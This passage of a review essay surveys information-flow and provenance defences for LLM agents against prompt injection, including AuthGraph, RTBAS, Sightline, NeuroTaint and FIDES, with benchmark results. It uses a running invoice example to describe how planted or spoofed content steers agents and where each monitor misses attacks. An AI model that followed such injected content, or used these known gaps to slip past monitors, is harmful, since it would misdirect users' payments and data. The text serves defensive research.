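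The abstract reports the last row, where the monitor had already seen every test run. The second row is more informative for a company whose users phrase requests in new ways. Sequeira and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the style of the requests. In their own collection, users usually typed at least one sensitive value, whereas the other two sets contain requests such as "read this file and pay the bill", where every sensitive value comes from an untrusted source. The invoice errand also takes its recipient from an untrusted source, so it belongs with the requests that Agent-Sentry handles worst.

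The graph also seems to improve speed more than accuracy. On the paper's own collection, the judge alone allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about as good as the full system with the learned classifier. But the judge alone took 2.4 seconds per run, while the full system called it for only 3.1% of decisions and averaged 0.07 seconds. With a less carefully written prompt, the judge alone allowed only 82.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks, which is a good reason not to depend on it.

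### Who reports the sources

Agent-Sentry relies on the model that runs the agent to report where each argument came from. It adds instructions to the system prompt and extra fields to every tool call, where the model records the value's sources and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The model may already have read the attacker's text by then, and that text could cause it to list the user's prompt as the source of an address that came from the web page. Agent-Sentry's instructions to its judge describe a similar pattern, in which an agent follows an instruction it has read but attributes the value to the user.

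The monitor therefore checks the reports against the log. It can verify that a value reported as copied appears in the named source, and it searches all earlier untrusted output for values of at least three characters. If it can't identify a source, it treats the source as unknown rather than trusted. These checks work well for email addresses and account numbers, which agents normally copy exactly. They are little help with the converted total, which appears in neither the invoice nor the web page. A match also doesn't always identify the source, because an address that appears in both the contacts and the message could have come from either. Sequeira and colleagues concede that the checks reduce the dependence on the model's own reports without removing it. A monitor could instead estimate influence by comparing meanings or by rerunning the model without one of its inputs, but these methods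 would introduce further errors and require more model calls.

Checking where arguments came from would miss some attacks even if every source were reported correctly. Suppose planted text persuades the assistant to send the invoice to somebody in the company's contacts. The recipient comes from the contacts and the email's text comes from the invoice, so every argument has a trusted source even though an outsider caused the email. Sequeira and colleagues claim that an injected action always has at least one argument value from an untrusted tool, but this email has none. To catch it from the graph, a monitor also has to record what led the assistant to choose the tool.

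### Separating the choice of tool from its arguments

*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the log of a run as a program and builds three graphs from it. The control-flow graph puts the prompts, model calls, thoughts, tool calls and results in the order they occurred. AgentArmor splits each tool call into one node for the tool's name and one for each argument. It then uses a language model to infer from the earlier prompts and results what led to the choice of tool, and records this as control-dependence edges into the name node.

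The data-flow graph leaves out the model calls and thoughts and adds edges from prompts and results to the arguments they supplied. The language model again judges where these edges go. The graph also includes data that doesn't appear in the log. A registry describes each tool's hidden inputs and outputs, such as the folder that appears on disk when an agent copies a code repository. The program dependence graph combines the data edges with the control-dependence edges.

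AgentArmor then gives every node a type, which includes a confidentiality level and an integrity level, each low, middle or high, and any rules for that node. The registry supplies types for known data and tools. A node with one incoming edge inherits its source's type, and a node with several takes the join of its sources' types. Finally, AgentArmor checks that no edge leads from higher to lower confidentiality or from lower to higher integrity, and that each node satisfies its own rules.

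In the paper's example, a user asks an email assistant to find messages from Alex, and one of the messages contains a planted request to transfer ten dollars. The analysis draws a control edge from that message to the name of the transfer tool, and data edges from the message to the recipient and the amount. All three nodes inherit low integrity, so a rule for the transfer tool blocks the call. In the contacts attack, the tool-name node would have low integrity even though the arguments did not, so a rule on that node could stop the email.

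The analysis depends on a language model that reads the same planted text as the agent. This model may be harder to mislead because it isn't carrying out the task, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that its reasoning is correct and that attackers may be able to exploit its mistakes.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o agents, AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) from 28% to 4% across nine styles of attack. It detected 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded and wrongly stopped 2% of harmless runs. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, it detected 85% and wrongly stopped 8%. The paper's ethics statement gives a detection rate of 95.75%, which doesn't match either figure and may be left over from an earlier draft.

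With AgentArmor, the agents completed 72% of tasks when nobody attacked them, compared with 73% without it. Under attack, they completed only 48%, partly because AgentArmor ends the whole run when it finds a violation. A run took about 21 seconds, and building the graphs took about 70% of that time.

Most of the missed attacks involved requests like "read my landlord's notice and follow its instructions precisely." AgentArmor has a setting that treats instructions in a file as trusted if the user has told the agent to follow them. Turning it off catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate tasks. The invoice errand has a similar problem. The user's request led to the choice of `send_email`, so the name node has high integrity. The recipient has low integrity whether it came from the message or the web page, and the types don't record which of the two sources the user meant.

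### Writing down the expected sources first

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, a dual-graph defence that does record it. Before the agent starts, a planning model receives only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes an authorization graph, which lists the expected tool calls in order and the permitted sources of each security-critical argument. CaMeL, another defence, also plans from the user's request alone. An attacker who controls only tool output cannot influence such a plan.

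AuthGraph allows four kinds of source:

| Allowed source | Meaning | How AuthGraph checks it |
|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | The value is in the user's request | A language model compares the two |
| `observation_direct` | The agent copied the value from the output of a named tool | Text search in that output, then a language model if the search fails |
| `observation_nl` | The agent derived the value from the output of a named tool, as in a summary | A language model decides |
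| `any` | The user left the choice open | No check |

For the invoice errand, a sensible plan would require the recipient to be copied directly from `read_message` and the text to derive from `read_invoice` and `open_page`. If the assistant uses an address from the exchange-rate page, a search of the message won't find it. In a similar example from the paper, a hotel listing contains a false flight code, and the plan accepts flight codes only from the flight search.

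A second language model draws a graph of the actual run. It reads everything the agent read, including the planted text, which may deceive it in the same way. Wang and colleagues accept this because they expect the deception to show up as a difference from the plan. In practice, the checker takes only the sequence of calls from this graph, ignoring the edges that represent the agent's reasoning, and looks for the argument values in the tools' original output. An ordinary log contains both the calls and the output, so most of the protection seems to come from the plan and the search for argument values.

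The checker compares the calls with the plan one by one. If a call appears out of place while planned steps remain, a language model decides whether it is a harmless extra step, such as looking up the date, or a sign of an attack. Once the planned steps run out, the checker blocks any call to a tool the plan doesn't authorize. The checker then examines the arguments.

A failed text search doesn't necessarily block the call, because a language model makes the final decision. Its instructions, printed in the appendix, tell it to reject a value only if it can quote a planted instruction demanding that value, and not merely because it can't trace the value. The model receives only the approved source's output, which in the hotel example contains neither the false flight code nor the planted instruction. A model that followed its instructions literally would therefore have to allow the code. A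 stricter checker would block any security-critical value that should be a direct copy but is missing from the approved source.

The plan also loses its isolation when a task depends on what the agent finds. If the user asks for replies to all urgent emails, the planner can't list the replies in advance. It marks the step for replanning, fixes a list of permitted tools, and later reads the emails to plan the rest. Text planted in the emails can influence that second plan but can't add tools to the list.

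On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%. When there were no attacks, the agents completed 76% of tasks, compared with 79% without the defence. On AgentDyn, the attack success rate fell from 39% to 2% and task completion from 53% to 51%. With GPT-4o mini, completion on AgentDyn fell more, from 50% to 37%. Without the argument check, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 1% to 18%, so checking the order and names of tools isn't enough. The defence increased the average time per task from 5.3 to 9.9 seconds and used about four times as many tokens.

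### When the right source has the wrong address

Checking sources fails if the attacker controls the approved source. In the invoice errand, an attacker may have sent the latest message while posing as the supplier, or altered the supplier's real message. The assistant then copies the recipient from `read_message`, as the plan requires. A plausible signature with the wrong address is enough, so the attacker doesn't have to plant an instruction.

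In an appendix to the AuthGraph paper, Wang and colleagues show why no adjustment to their rules would help. Let $\pi$ reduce a run to what AuthGraph compares, which is the sequence of tools and the type of source for each argument. An honest run $h$ and an attacked run $a$ can then satisfy

$$\pi(h) = \pi(a).$$

Any test that uses only this information must produce the same result for both runs. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to invite Alice to a code project and says that her details are in a file. An attacker has put another address in the file, and the agent invites the attacker while still following the plan.

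Wang and colleagues leave such cases outside the scope of their defence. They argue that a user who tells an agent to rely on a file has chosen to trust it, and that a monitor shouldn't overrule that choice. This is reasonable when the user has explicitly asked the agent to follow a document's instructions, but less convincing for the invoice errand. A user who asks for an email to "the supplier whose address is in the latest message" wants to reach the supplier, may have mentioned the message only to save typing, and hasn't vouched for whatever address it contains.

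About 40% of AgentDyn tasks explicitly delegate trust to a file, email or other source in this way. AuthGraph missed two attacks in 60 samples of this kind, and the reported results exclude both. Including them would hardly change the scores, but having only two misses doesn't show that the problem is rare. Wang and colleagues explain that in most of the other samples, the agent ignored the planted instructions or the attack left other signs. If an attacker only puts a false address in an otherwise ordinary message, there is no planted instruction for the agent to refuse.

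Agent-Sentry's judge has a related weakness. It looks for passages that address the agent or give it orders, and it trusts values from the ordinary content around them. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the judge won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks real but contains the attacker's account number.

An independent record can help because the attacker would have to change it too. The assistant could look up the supplier in the company's contacts and send the email only if the address there matches the one in the message. The recipient argument would then need two incoming edges, one from the message and one from a source the sender doesn't control. Agent-Sentry already classes a contacts tool as trusted, but it doesn't use its list of familiar values to make this comparison. It won't approve an address that came from an untrusted message, even if the address is on the list.

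The record has to be independent of the emails it is used to check. If the assistant updates the contacts whenever an email announces a new address, an attacker can change the record first and ask for the invoice later. A first-time supplier has no entry, and an existing supplier may really have changed address, which is also the most obvious claim for an attacker to make.

In those cases the monitor can ask the user. Because it tracks the source of each argument, it can ask only about the recipient, show that the address came from the message and differs from the one on file, and skip the question when the two addresses match. That should produce far fewer questions than asking about every email that follows an untrusted message. But the user may also be unable to tell whether the address is genuine, in which case they should call the supplier on a number they already have, not one from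 the same message.

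## Tracing influence through what the model writes

Suppose the email to the supplier says that the total includes a discount for late delivery. The discount may come from the invoice, from a request in the message, or from the model's attempt to reconcile the two. The log records that the model call took in both texts and produced the email, but not which text led to that sentence. A finer graph doesn't record this either.

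Conservative propagation assumes that everything in the context influenced the output. A monitor that instead estimates which parts did will let more harmless work through, but it may miss a real flow.

### Assuming that everything counts

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that conservative propagation is sound but may be too restrictive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through language models as an open problem and accepts conservative propagation for now.

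Sound here means that every flow from the labelled context is marked. If a stranger's email enters the context with a trusted label, the join will also be wrong.

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) gives one measure of how much the rule overstates flows in programs that insert values into a prompt template and also contain a dangerous operation. In a sample of 62 files, only 110 of 353 pairs of a value and a dangerous operation had a real flow between them, so assuming a flow in every case is wrong for 69% of the pairs.

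*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much less excess at the model call itself. In programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, only 12–14% of the values in a prompt did not reach the model's answer. The two results are compatible because a value must pass through both the model and the surrounding code to reach a dangerous operation. An agent's context also fills up with the results of earlier steps, many of which are unrelated to the next tool call.

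### Answering again from fewer inputs

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, keep only the labels of the inputs that an answer needs. The model first writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ from the full context $C$. The method then tries more permissive labels. For each candidate label $L'$, it keeps only the documents whose own labels are at or below $L'$, and calculates how probable the original answer would have been from this reduced context. It measures this by the answer's perplexity,

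$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x, C) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{|y|} p(y_i \mid x, C, y_{<i})\right)^{-1/|y|},$$

which is 1 if the model was certain of every token and rises as the tokens become less probable. A candidate passes if

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x, C_{L'}) - \text{PPL}(y \mid x, C) \le \lambda,$$

where $C_{L'}$ is the reduced context and $\lambda$ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. The search starts from the label of the full context and moves down the lattice, giving up on a branch when a label fails. Finally, the model answers again from the reduced context, and the new answer gets the more permissive label.

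Suppose that, after the invoice errand, the user asks for a summary of the invoice. Under conservative propagation, the summary is labeled private and untrusted because the supplier's message is still in the context. Removing the message hardly changes the probability of the summary, so the assistant can regenerate the summary without it and label the result private but trusted. This doesn't work for the email to the supplier, because removing the message makes the address improbable and removing the invoice makes the total improbable, so the email still needs declassification.

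The second answer makes mistakes much less dangerous. If the method wrongly decides that a document didn't matter, the model writes the final answer without it, so the document can't contribute any text. A small implicit flow remains, because the removed documents helped determine which label passed. With the four labels in the invoice example, that choice can carry at most two bits.

This method can still drop a message that the answer needs, because perplexity averages over the whole text and a short but important detail can get lost in a long one. Suppose an assistant is writing an email and the message contains the recipient's address. With the message, the model gives every token of the email a probability of 0.9. Without it, the ten tokens of the address fall to 0.01. In an email of 20 tokens, perplexity rises from 1.1 to 10.5. In an email of 200 tokens it rises only to 1.4, so a tolerance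 of 0.5 would drop the message and leave the assistant without the address.

Searching by label also saves work, since a context with many documents may contain only a few different labels. Siddiqui and colleagues prove that the search finds all the minimal labels if adding documents never makes the original answer less probable. Real models don't always meet this condition, so in practice the search is a heuristic.

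They tested the method on made-up personal details, news articles and agent conversations. It found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases on each dataset, and improved the label in at least half. On the agent conversations, its label was more permissive than the baseline's in over 85% of cases. The baseline had the model predict the label of its own output. The 75% figure is more useful because a permissive label can be wrong.

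### Hiding what the next step doesn't need

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *RTBAS* that this search would take 16 to 64 extra model calls in a typical lattice with four to six levels. Their system instead uses a screener that goes through the history once before each step and picks out the relevant parts.

RTBAS divides the agent's history into labelled regions and joins the labels of those the screener marks as relevant to the next step. It then blanks out every region whose label isn't at or below the joined label, and the agent writes its next tool call from what is left. If the tool's policy doesn't permit the joined label, RTBAS asks the user to confirm the call.

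In the invoice errand, a good screener selects the request, the message and the invoice. Their joined label is private and untrusted, so RTBAS blanks nothing and prompts the user about the email. If the screener misses the message, RTBAS blanks it and the assistant has no address. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that a screener's mistakes can reduce the agent's usefulness but not its security.

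That argument depends on the labels. RTBAS treats a region without a label as public and trusted, so it would leave an unlabelled message in view without a warning. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label, which is safer.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model that receives the history with numbered regions and lists the relevant ones. The other uses attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes a new one. Commercial models don't expose these weights, so a small open model processes the agent's text again. RTBAS combines the small model's attention weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output's probability is to each weight. A small neural network then uses the results to classify each region as relevant or not.

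Attention scores overlap a good deal between data that a tool call depended on and data that it didn't. When the agent ran on Claude, 44% of the first group scored below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, as did roughly three quarters or more of the second. The trained classifier was right 81% of the time on test data. Its training data came from 40 AgentDojo cases, and AgentDojo was also the main test of the whole system, so the results may be too favorable.

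On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. It didn't track one possible injection, which appeared in text with the user's trusted label. Under attack, task completion fell by less than 1% with the language-model screener and by 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, it fell by 10% and 7.4%, respectively.

The losses were concentrated in tasks set in the workplace chat app Slack, where the agent often has to read an untrusted website and act on its contents. The agent completed 22% of these tasks with one screener and 33% with the other. The test skipped every call that violated the policy instead of asking a user to approve it, so completion would be higher with a user who approved the legitimate calls. On banking tasks, RTBAS roughly doubled the running time, from 4.4 seconds to 9.7 with the language-model screener and 8.7 with the attention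 screener.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks in which an agent might reveal private data while shopping, making payments or booking flights. The table gives the number of tasks with each kind of mistake:

| Method | Asked the user unnecessarily | Hid private data that the task needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every tool call | 11 | 0 |
| Hide all private data | 0 | 19 |
| RTBAS with the language-model screener | 3 | 4 |
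| RTBAS with the attention screener | 6 | 4 |

(The paper's written definitions of the two error rates are the wrong way round, but its results and discussion fit only this reading.)

Zhong and colleagues tested how often each screener identified exactly which categories of private data had gone into a tool call. The language-model screener was right 70% of the time. The attention screener was right 57% of the time, about the same as assuming that every category had gone in. The categories matter even when RTBAS is right to ask the user about a purchase, because it could use them to show that the purchase would reveal a card number but not a home address.

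### Measuring influence inside the model

*GIF* (2026) presents a method that uses the model's own calculations to put an upper limit on how much information about small, hypothetical random changes to a stretch of the input could reach the output. A computer-checked proof shows that the limit holds locally under certain regularity assumptions. In the paper's own tests on injection and privacy leaks, the method found nearly all the flows.

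Testing only small changes can underestimate influence when the model is confident. Suppose one word in a message makes the assistant approve a payment with near certainty. Slightly changing the numbers that represent this word barely affects the decision, so the measured influence is close to zero, even though replacing the word could reverse the decision.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two possible output tokens. The first has a score of $\beta u$, where $u$ represents the input, and the second always has a score of 0. At $u = 1$ and $\beta = 20$, the model almost always chooses the first token, and the gradient of its log-probability with respect to $u$ is only

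$$\frac{\beta}{1 + e^{\beta}} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{-8}.$$

At $u = -1$, the model chooses the second token, so the input determines the output even though its local influence at $u = 1$ is almost zero.

Measuring influence by removing inputs has a different weakness. If the invoice total appears in both the message and the invoice, the model can still get it from one when the other is removed, so neither seems to matter. A monitor that therefore drops both labels misses a real flow. The method of Siddiqui and colleagues avoids this because the model must answer again from the remaining inputs, and the new answer carries their labels.

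Sightline, the tool that Xu and colleagues built, measures attention instead. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights. For head $h$ and output position $t$, the attention to an input $S$ is

$$m_t^h(S) = \sum_{i \in S} a_{ti}^h,$$

where $a_{ti}^h$ is the weight on token $i$. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, attention is the only operation that moves information from one token's position to another. Xu and colleagues prove that an input to which no later position attends can't affect the output, at least for small changes.

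In practice, every input gets a little attention. Xu and colleagues also prove that a head can attend heavily to an input without using it, and that an input can determine the output while receiving almost no attention. A cut-off on attention would therefore flag some inputs that weren't used and miss some that were. Sightline instead records, for each head, the average and peak attention to each input and the input's share of the attention to the whole prompt. A statistical model trained on labelled examples combines these measurements into a single score for the input.

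Sightline then chooses a cut-off that limits how often it misses a flow. It takes a set of repository families with known flows and draws one flow from each. If there are $n$ families and the acceptable miss rate is $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $k$-th lowest score, where

$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor.$$

With 1,000 families and a miss rate of 1%, $k$ is 10, so the cut-off is the tenth-lowest score. A flow drawn in the same way from a new family has at most a 1% chance of scoring below it.

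Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on four small open models. They used the majority vote of three language models as the correct answer for whether each input had reached the output. At the 1% setting, Sightline removed 44–66% of the false flows that conservative propagation reports, compared with 22–38% for the best alternative on each model. But only 12–14% of the inputs had false flows, so Sightline removed the labels of about five to nine inputs in every hundred. In doing so, it missed about one real flow in every hundred.

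The test also included prompts with unique planted values, and Sightline found all 476 cases in which the model copied one into its answer. RTBAS's attention screener, which Xu and colleagues reimplemented and retrained, found only 42–77% of them, depending on the model. On the 20% of outputs in which the models were most confident, Sightline ranked a real flow above a false one 91–96% of the time. A version of *GIF* that Xu and colleagues adapted to longer outputs scored 63–75% on the same measure, and guessing would score 50%.

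Sightline was also more useful on an agent. In 120 steps from AgentDojo attacks on an agent running Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, compared with 38% for the nearest alternative, while missing 3.9% of real flows. A policy that blocked any consequential tool call with an untrusted label still stopped all 34 attack calls, but with so few calls, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%.

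Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, while one language model took about 13 seconds to judge a single input. When a model's attention weights aren't available, Sightline can run the text through an open model instead. This worked about as well in tests, but the tests used the other small open models as stand-ins for closed ones, and a large commercial model might behave differently.

The miss rate is an average over calls that resemble the calibration data. Calibration doesn't rule out an attacker trying many versions of a text until one influences the agent while drawing little attention. A miss is also more serious in Sightline than in RTBAS, because Sightline removes the label and leaves the output unchanged. A developer could combine the two by using Sightline to select the inputs and then having the model regenerate the output from only those.

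### Four tests for content and one for control

NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues' auditor, works without access to the model's internals. For each sink, it collects the sources with a recorded path to it and compares their text with the tool call's arguments. It applies four tests in order, starting with the most exact, which takes the least compute, and ending with the most general.

The first test uses a canary token, a random marker that NeuroTaint adds to a source's output while the agent runs. The score is 1 if the marker appears in a sink and 0 otherwise. A match is strong evidence, but the test works only if the monitor can alter the source's output and the model copies the marker along with the content. Cai and colleagues say that a marker at the end of a document survives summaries that cut off the end, but such a summary would surely lose the marker too.

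The second test looks for partial copying through the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the source $s$ and the argument $a$:

$$\sigma_2 = \frac{|\text{LCS}(s,a)|}{\min(|s|,|a|)}.$$

NeuroTaint reports a flow when the score is 0.15 or above. A subsequence keeps the order of the text but may skip parts of it, so if the test compares single characters, a short email address will match almost any long message. NeuroTaint raised very few false alarms on unrelated text, so it presumably compares words or unbroken passages.

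The third test looks for similar meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector $\mathbf{e}$, with similar texts pointing in similar directions, and NeuroTaint calculates

$$\sigma_3 = \frac{\mathbf{e}(s) \cdot \mathbf{e}(a)}{\|\mathbf{e}(s)\|\,\|\mathbf{e}(a)\|}.$$

The threshold is normally 0.60, but it is 0.85 for text retrieved from memory or a document database. This test can match "forward all emails to the archive" with "copy the archiving service on every message", although they share few words.

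A single planted sentence has little effect on the vector for a whole web page, so the fourth test splits the source into chunks of a few sentences and compares each with the argument. It reports a flow if a chunk passes the similarity threshold and coverage is at least 0.10. The paper gives no formula for coverage.

If all four tests find nothing, NeuroTaint looks for implicit flow. In one of the paper's examples, an email disguised as a policy update tells the agent to forward all mail to an attacker. The agent later forwards an ordinary customer message, which contains nothing from the policy email. NeuroTaint replaces the policy email with neutral text, such as a statement that the search found nothing relevant. It then gives a language model both versions of the history and asks whether the agent would have made the same call with the same arguments after the replacement. If the model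 answers no, NeuroTaint treats that as evidence that the email influenced the action.

NeuroTaint runs this counterfactual test by having a language model predict what the agent would have done, rather than by rerunning the agent. The paper's example describes querying the agent again, but the printed prompt is for a prediction. The same model produces the confidence score, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge isn't a calibrated probability. Rerunning the agent several times would directly estimate how often it makes the call without the email, but would take more compute and require simulated tools.

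The prompts are also short, averaging 457 tokens for the queries with recorded token counts. Each prompt has to include two versions of the history, so the histories must be brief. An undefended agent in Zhong and colleagues' banking tests used about 2,700 tokens per task, and its behaviour would probably be harder to predict.

When several sources could have influenced a call, NeuroTaint replaces them one at a time. This works if the agent needed both of two messages, since replacing either would stop the call. It can fail if either message would have been enough, such as when two messages each ask the assistant to forward the invoice. The language model can correctly predict that the call would still happen if only one message were replaced, so NeuroTaint concludes that neither influenced it. Replacing all the untrusted sources together would show that they mattered, and a further search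 could identify which ones.

Another gap arises because NeuroTaint runs the counterfactual test only when the content tests find nothing. In the earlier attack, a planted message gets the invoice sent to one of the company's contacts. Suppose the monitor treats the invoice as a source because it is private. The content tests would find the invoice text in the email and report a flow from the invoice. As the paper describes the procedure, NeuroTaint would then never test whether the message caused the email.

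### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, to test whether a detector can recognise a flow from a particular source to a particular sink. Half the scenarios contain such a flow by design. With GPT-4.1 mini running the agents, NeuroTaint reported 203 flows, of which 187 were real. Its precision, the share of reported flows that were real, was therefore 0.921. Its recall, the share of the 200 real flows that it reported, was 0.935. The errors were unevenly distributed:

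| Type of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text or markers | 60 | none |
| A fragment of a longer source | 15 | none |
| A source marked trusted or left unlabelled | 10 | none |
| Content reworded over several steps | 42 | 7 missed |
| Content carried between sessions or agents | 30 | 2 missed |
| Borderline rewording | 3 | 1 missed |
| A changed action without copied content | 40 | 3 missed |
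| Source and sink present, but no flow | 140 | 1 false alarm |
| Clean runs | 40 | none |
| Same topic, but no flow | 14 | 14 false alarms |
| Text the model could write from general knowledge | 6 | 1 false alarm |

NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in every scenario where the source and the sink merely shared a topic. This is a serious problem for an office assistant, whose incoming and outgoing messages are often about the same thing. If the supplier asks about the March invoice and the assistant answers a separate request about the same invoice, a high similarity score is weak evidence of where the answer came from. Same-topic scenarios make up only 7% of those without a flow. If they made up half and everything else stayed the same, precision would fall to about 0.65, and the rarity of attacks in normal use would lower it further.

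The paper also gives a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 for what it calls safe-control policies. If these policies apply to the scenarios without a flow, NeuroTaint was less likely to raise an alarm in the very scenarios where any alarm would be false. A company couldn't set the threshold this way in practice, because it wouldn't know in advance which runs were harmless.

Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, a defence that enforces labels while the agent runs. FIDES had a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.540, but it reported no flows on four of the 20 frameworks (Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern), which account for 40 of its 92 misses. It found between 40% and 80% of the flows on each of the other 16, so its failure on the four is at least as likely to come from a fault in how it was connected to them as from a weakness in its design.

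Leaving out these four frameworks raises FIDES's recall to 0.675, still well below NeuroTaint's 0.919 on the remaining 16. However, the comparison provides little evidence about conservative propagation. FIDES also missed six of the 15 scenarios in which the agent copied a marker word for word. Within a single session, a system that gives every output the labels of its whole context would catch all of these if it had labelled the source correctly.

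The two systems performed almost equally on two existing benchmarks, which measure unsafe actions rather than flows. Their scores on ToolEmu were identical, and NeuroTaint's recall on InjecAgent was less than half a percentage point higher. NeuroTaint therefore showed a clear advantage only on the benchmark that its developers designed around the kinds of flow it detects.

Cai and colleagues also had a second language model review the 203 reported flows and decide which to block. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows. However, its instructions were to treat test markers as unsafe and topical overlap as safe. Both are features of TaintBench, so the result probably overstates how well a reviewer would do on ordinary logs.

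When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents instead, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, but its precision was still 0.889. Cai and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the stronger model ignoring planted instructions before they could reach a sink. TaintBench labels each scenario by its design, so a detector that reports nothing is still marked as missing a flow when the agent ignored the planted text and no flow occurred. FIDES's recall fell by a similar proportion, from 0.540 to 0.295, which supports this explanation.

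The recall of 0.547 therefore doesn't measure how many actual flows NeuroTaint missed. To measure that, the benchmark would have to record whether a flow took place in each run. For copied text, researchers could plant unique values, as Xu and colleagues did in their test, because a unique value that appears in an answer must have come from where it was planted. For implicit flows, they would have to run the agent repeatedly with and without the source and compare what it did.

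## Keeping untrusted data away from the model that decides

A monitor has to estimate influence only because the model that chooses the next action has read everything. If the planning model never reads the supplier's message, the message can't affect which tool it picks. Ordinary software can then carry the address from one tool to the next and record the edge, much as TaintDroid tracks data when an app copies a variable.

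The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but reads only trusted text, and a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. FIDES and CaMeL both build on this pattern. FIDES's planner chooses one step at a time, while CaMeL's writes a whole program at the start.

### FIDES: hiding results in variables

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al.) presents FIDES, which labels every message, tool call, argument and stored variable. A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. The join of two such labels is their intersection.

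The conversation history has a label too, and FIDES compares each tool result with it. If part of a result has a more restrictive label, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the history keeps its label. The invoice errand would go as follows:

1. The user's request enters the history, which is trusted and public.
2. The planner calls `read_message`. FIDES stores the untrusted text as `#message`.
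3. The planner calls a tool named `query_llm` with the question "What is the supplier's email address?" and the name `#message`. The quarantined model reads the message and answers. FIDES stores the answer as `#address` and labels it untrusted.
4. The planner calls `read_invoice` and obtains the total in the same way, as `#total`, which FIDES labels private.
5. The planner requests an email to `#address` that contains `#total`. FIDES substitutes the values, each with its own label, and checks the policy before sending anything.

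The choice of tool is trusted, the recipient is untrusted and the total is private. All three would have the same label under conservative propagation. Instructions planted in the message can't add a payment or a second email because the planner never reads them. They can still change the recipient's address, since the quarantined model reads them and may return the address they give.

Whether FIDES sends the email depends on the policy. The strictest policy in the paper allows a consequential call only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted, so it blocks the email. For their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues gave `send_email` a looser rule. It allows an email if the recipients are allowed to read its contents and it contains no untrusted link, or if the planner chose the call in a trusted context. The invoice email meets the last condition, but so does the same email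 addressed to an attacker. Costa and colleagues also describe a policy that requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text, which would block both emails.

### Why a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit

Sometimes the planner needs information from the untrusted text. Suppose the user wants the total sent only if the latest message asks for it. The planner can send that question to the quarantined model, restrict the answer to yes or no, and then read the answer. Constrained decoding enforces the restriction by preventing the model from generating anything outside a given format. An attacker who plants text in the message can still change the answer, but can't add words to it.

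If the planner sees nothing else that depends on the message, every possible message falls into one of two groups, those that produce a yes and those that produce a no. The planner can't distinguish between two messages in the same group. With $n$ permitted answers, the text can convey at most

$$\log_2 n \text{ bits},$$

which is one bit for yes or no and about 1.6 bits for a choice among three tasks. The limit applies to each answer, so ten yes-or-no questions can convey ten bits, enough to select one of 1,024 courses of action. A policy that relies on the limit should therefore also restrict the number of questions.

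FIDES includes an answer's type in the answer's label and orders types by how much information they can hold, from Booleans up to free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted Boolean where it would reject an untrusted string. This limits how much an attacker can communicate, but an attacker who controls one Boolean can still do a lot of damage if it decides whether to pay an invoice.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

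In the AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored, such as a call that AgentDojo counted as a success even though the policy had blocked it. With the policies off, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES because the planner could reveal hidden text to itself and act on it.

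The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them. The agents without hiding had labels and policies but read every tool result directly. OpenAI's o1 is an early reasoning model.

| Model and protection | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, policies without hiding | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
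| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, none | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, policies without hiding | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Hiding raised completion under the policies by an average of 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1 across the four settings. Even so, FIDES with o1 completed 61% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same model without protection. Unlike the other settings, Travel gained little from hiding because the policies let many of its tools run in an untrusted context. GPT-4o also often mishandled the variables there.

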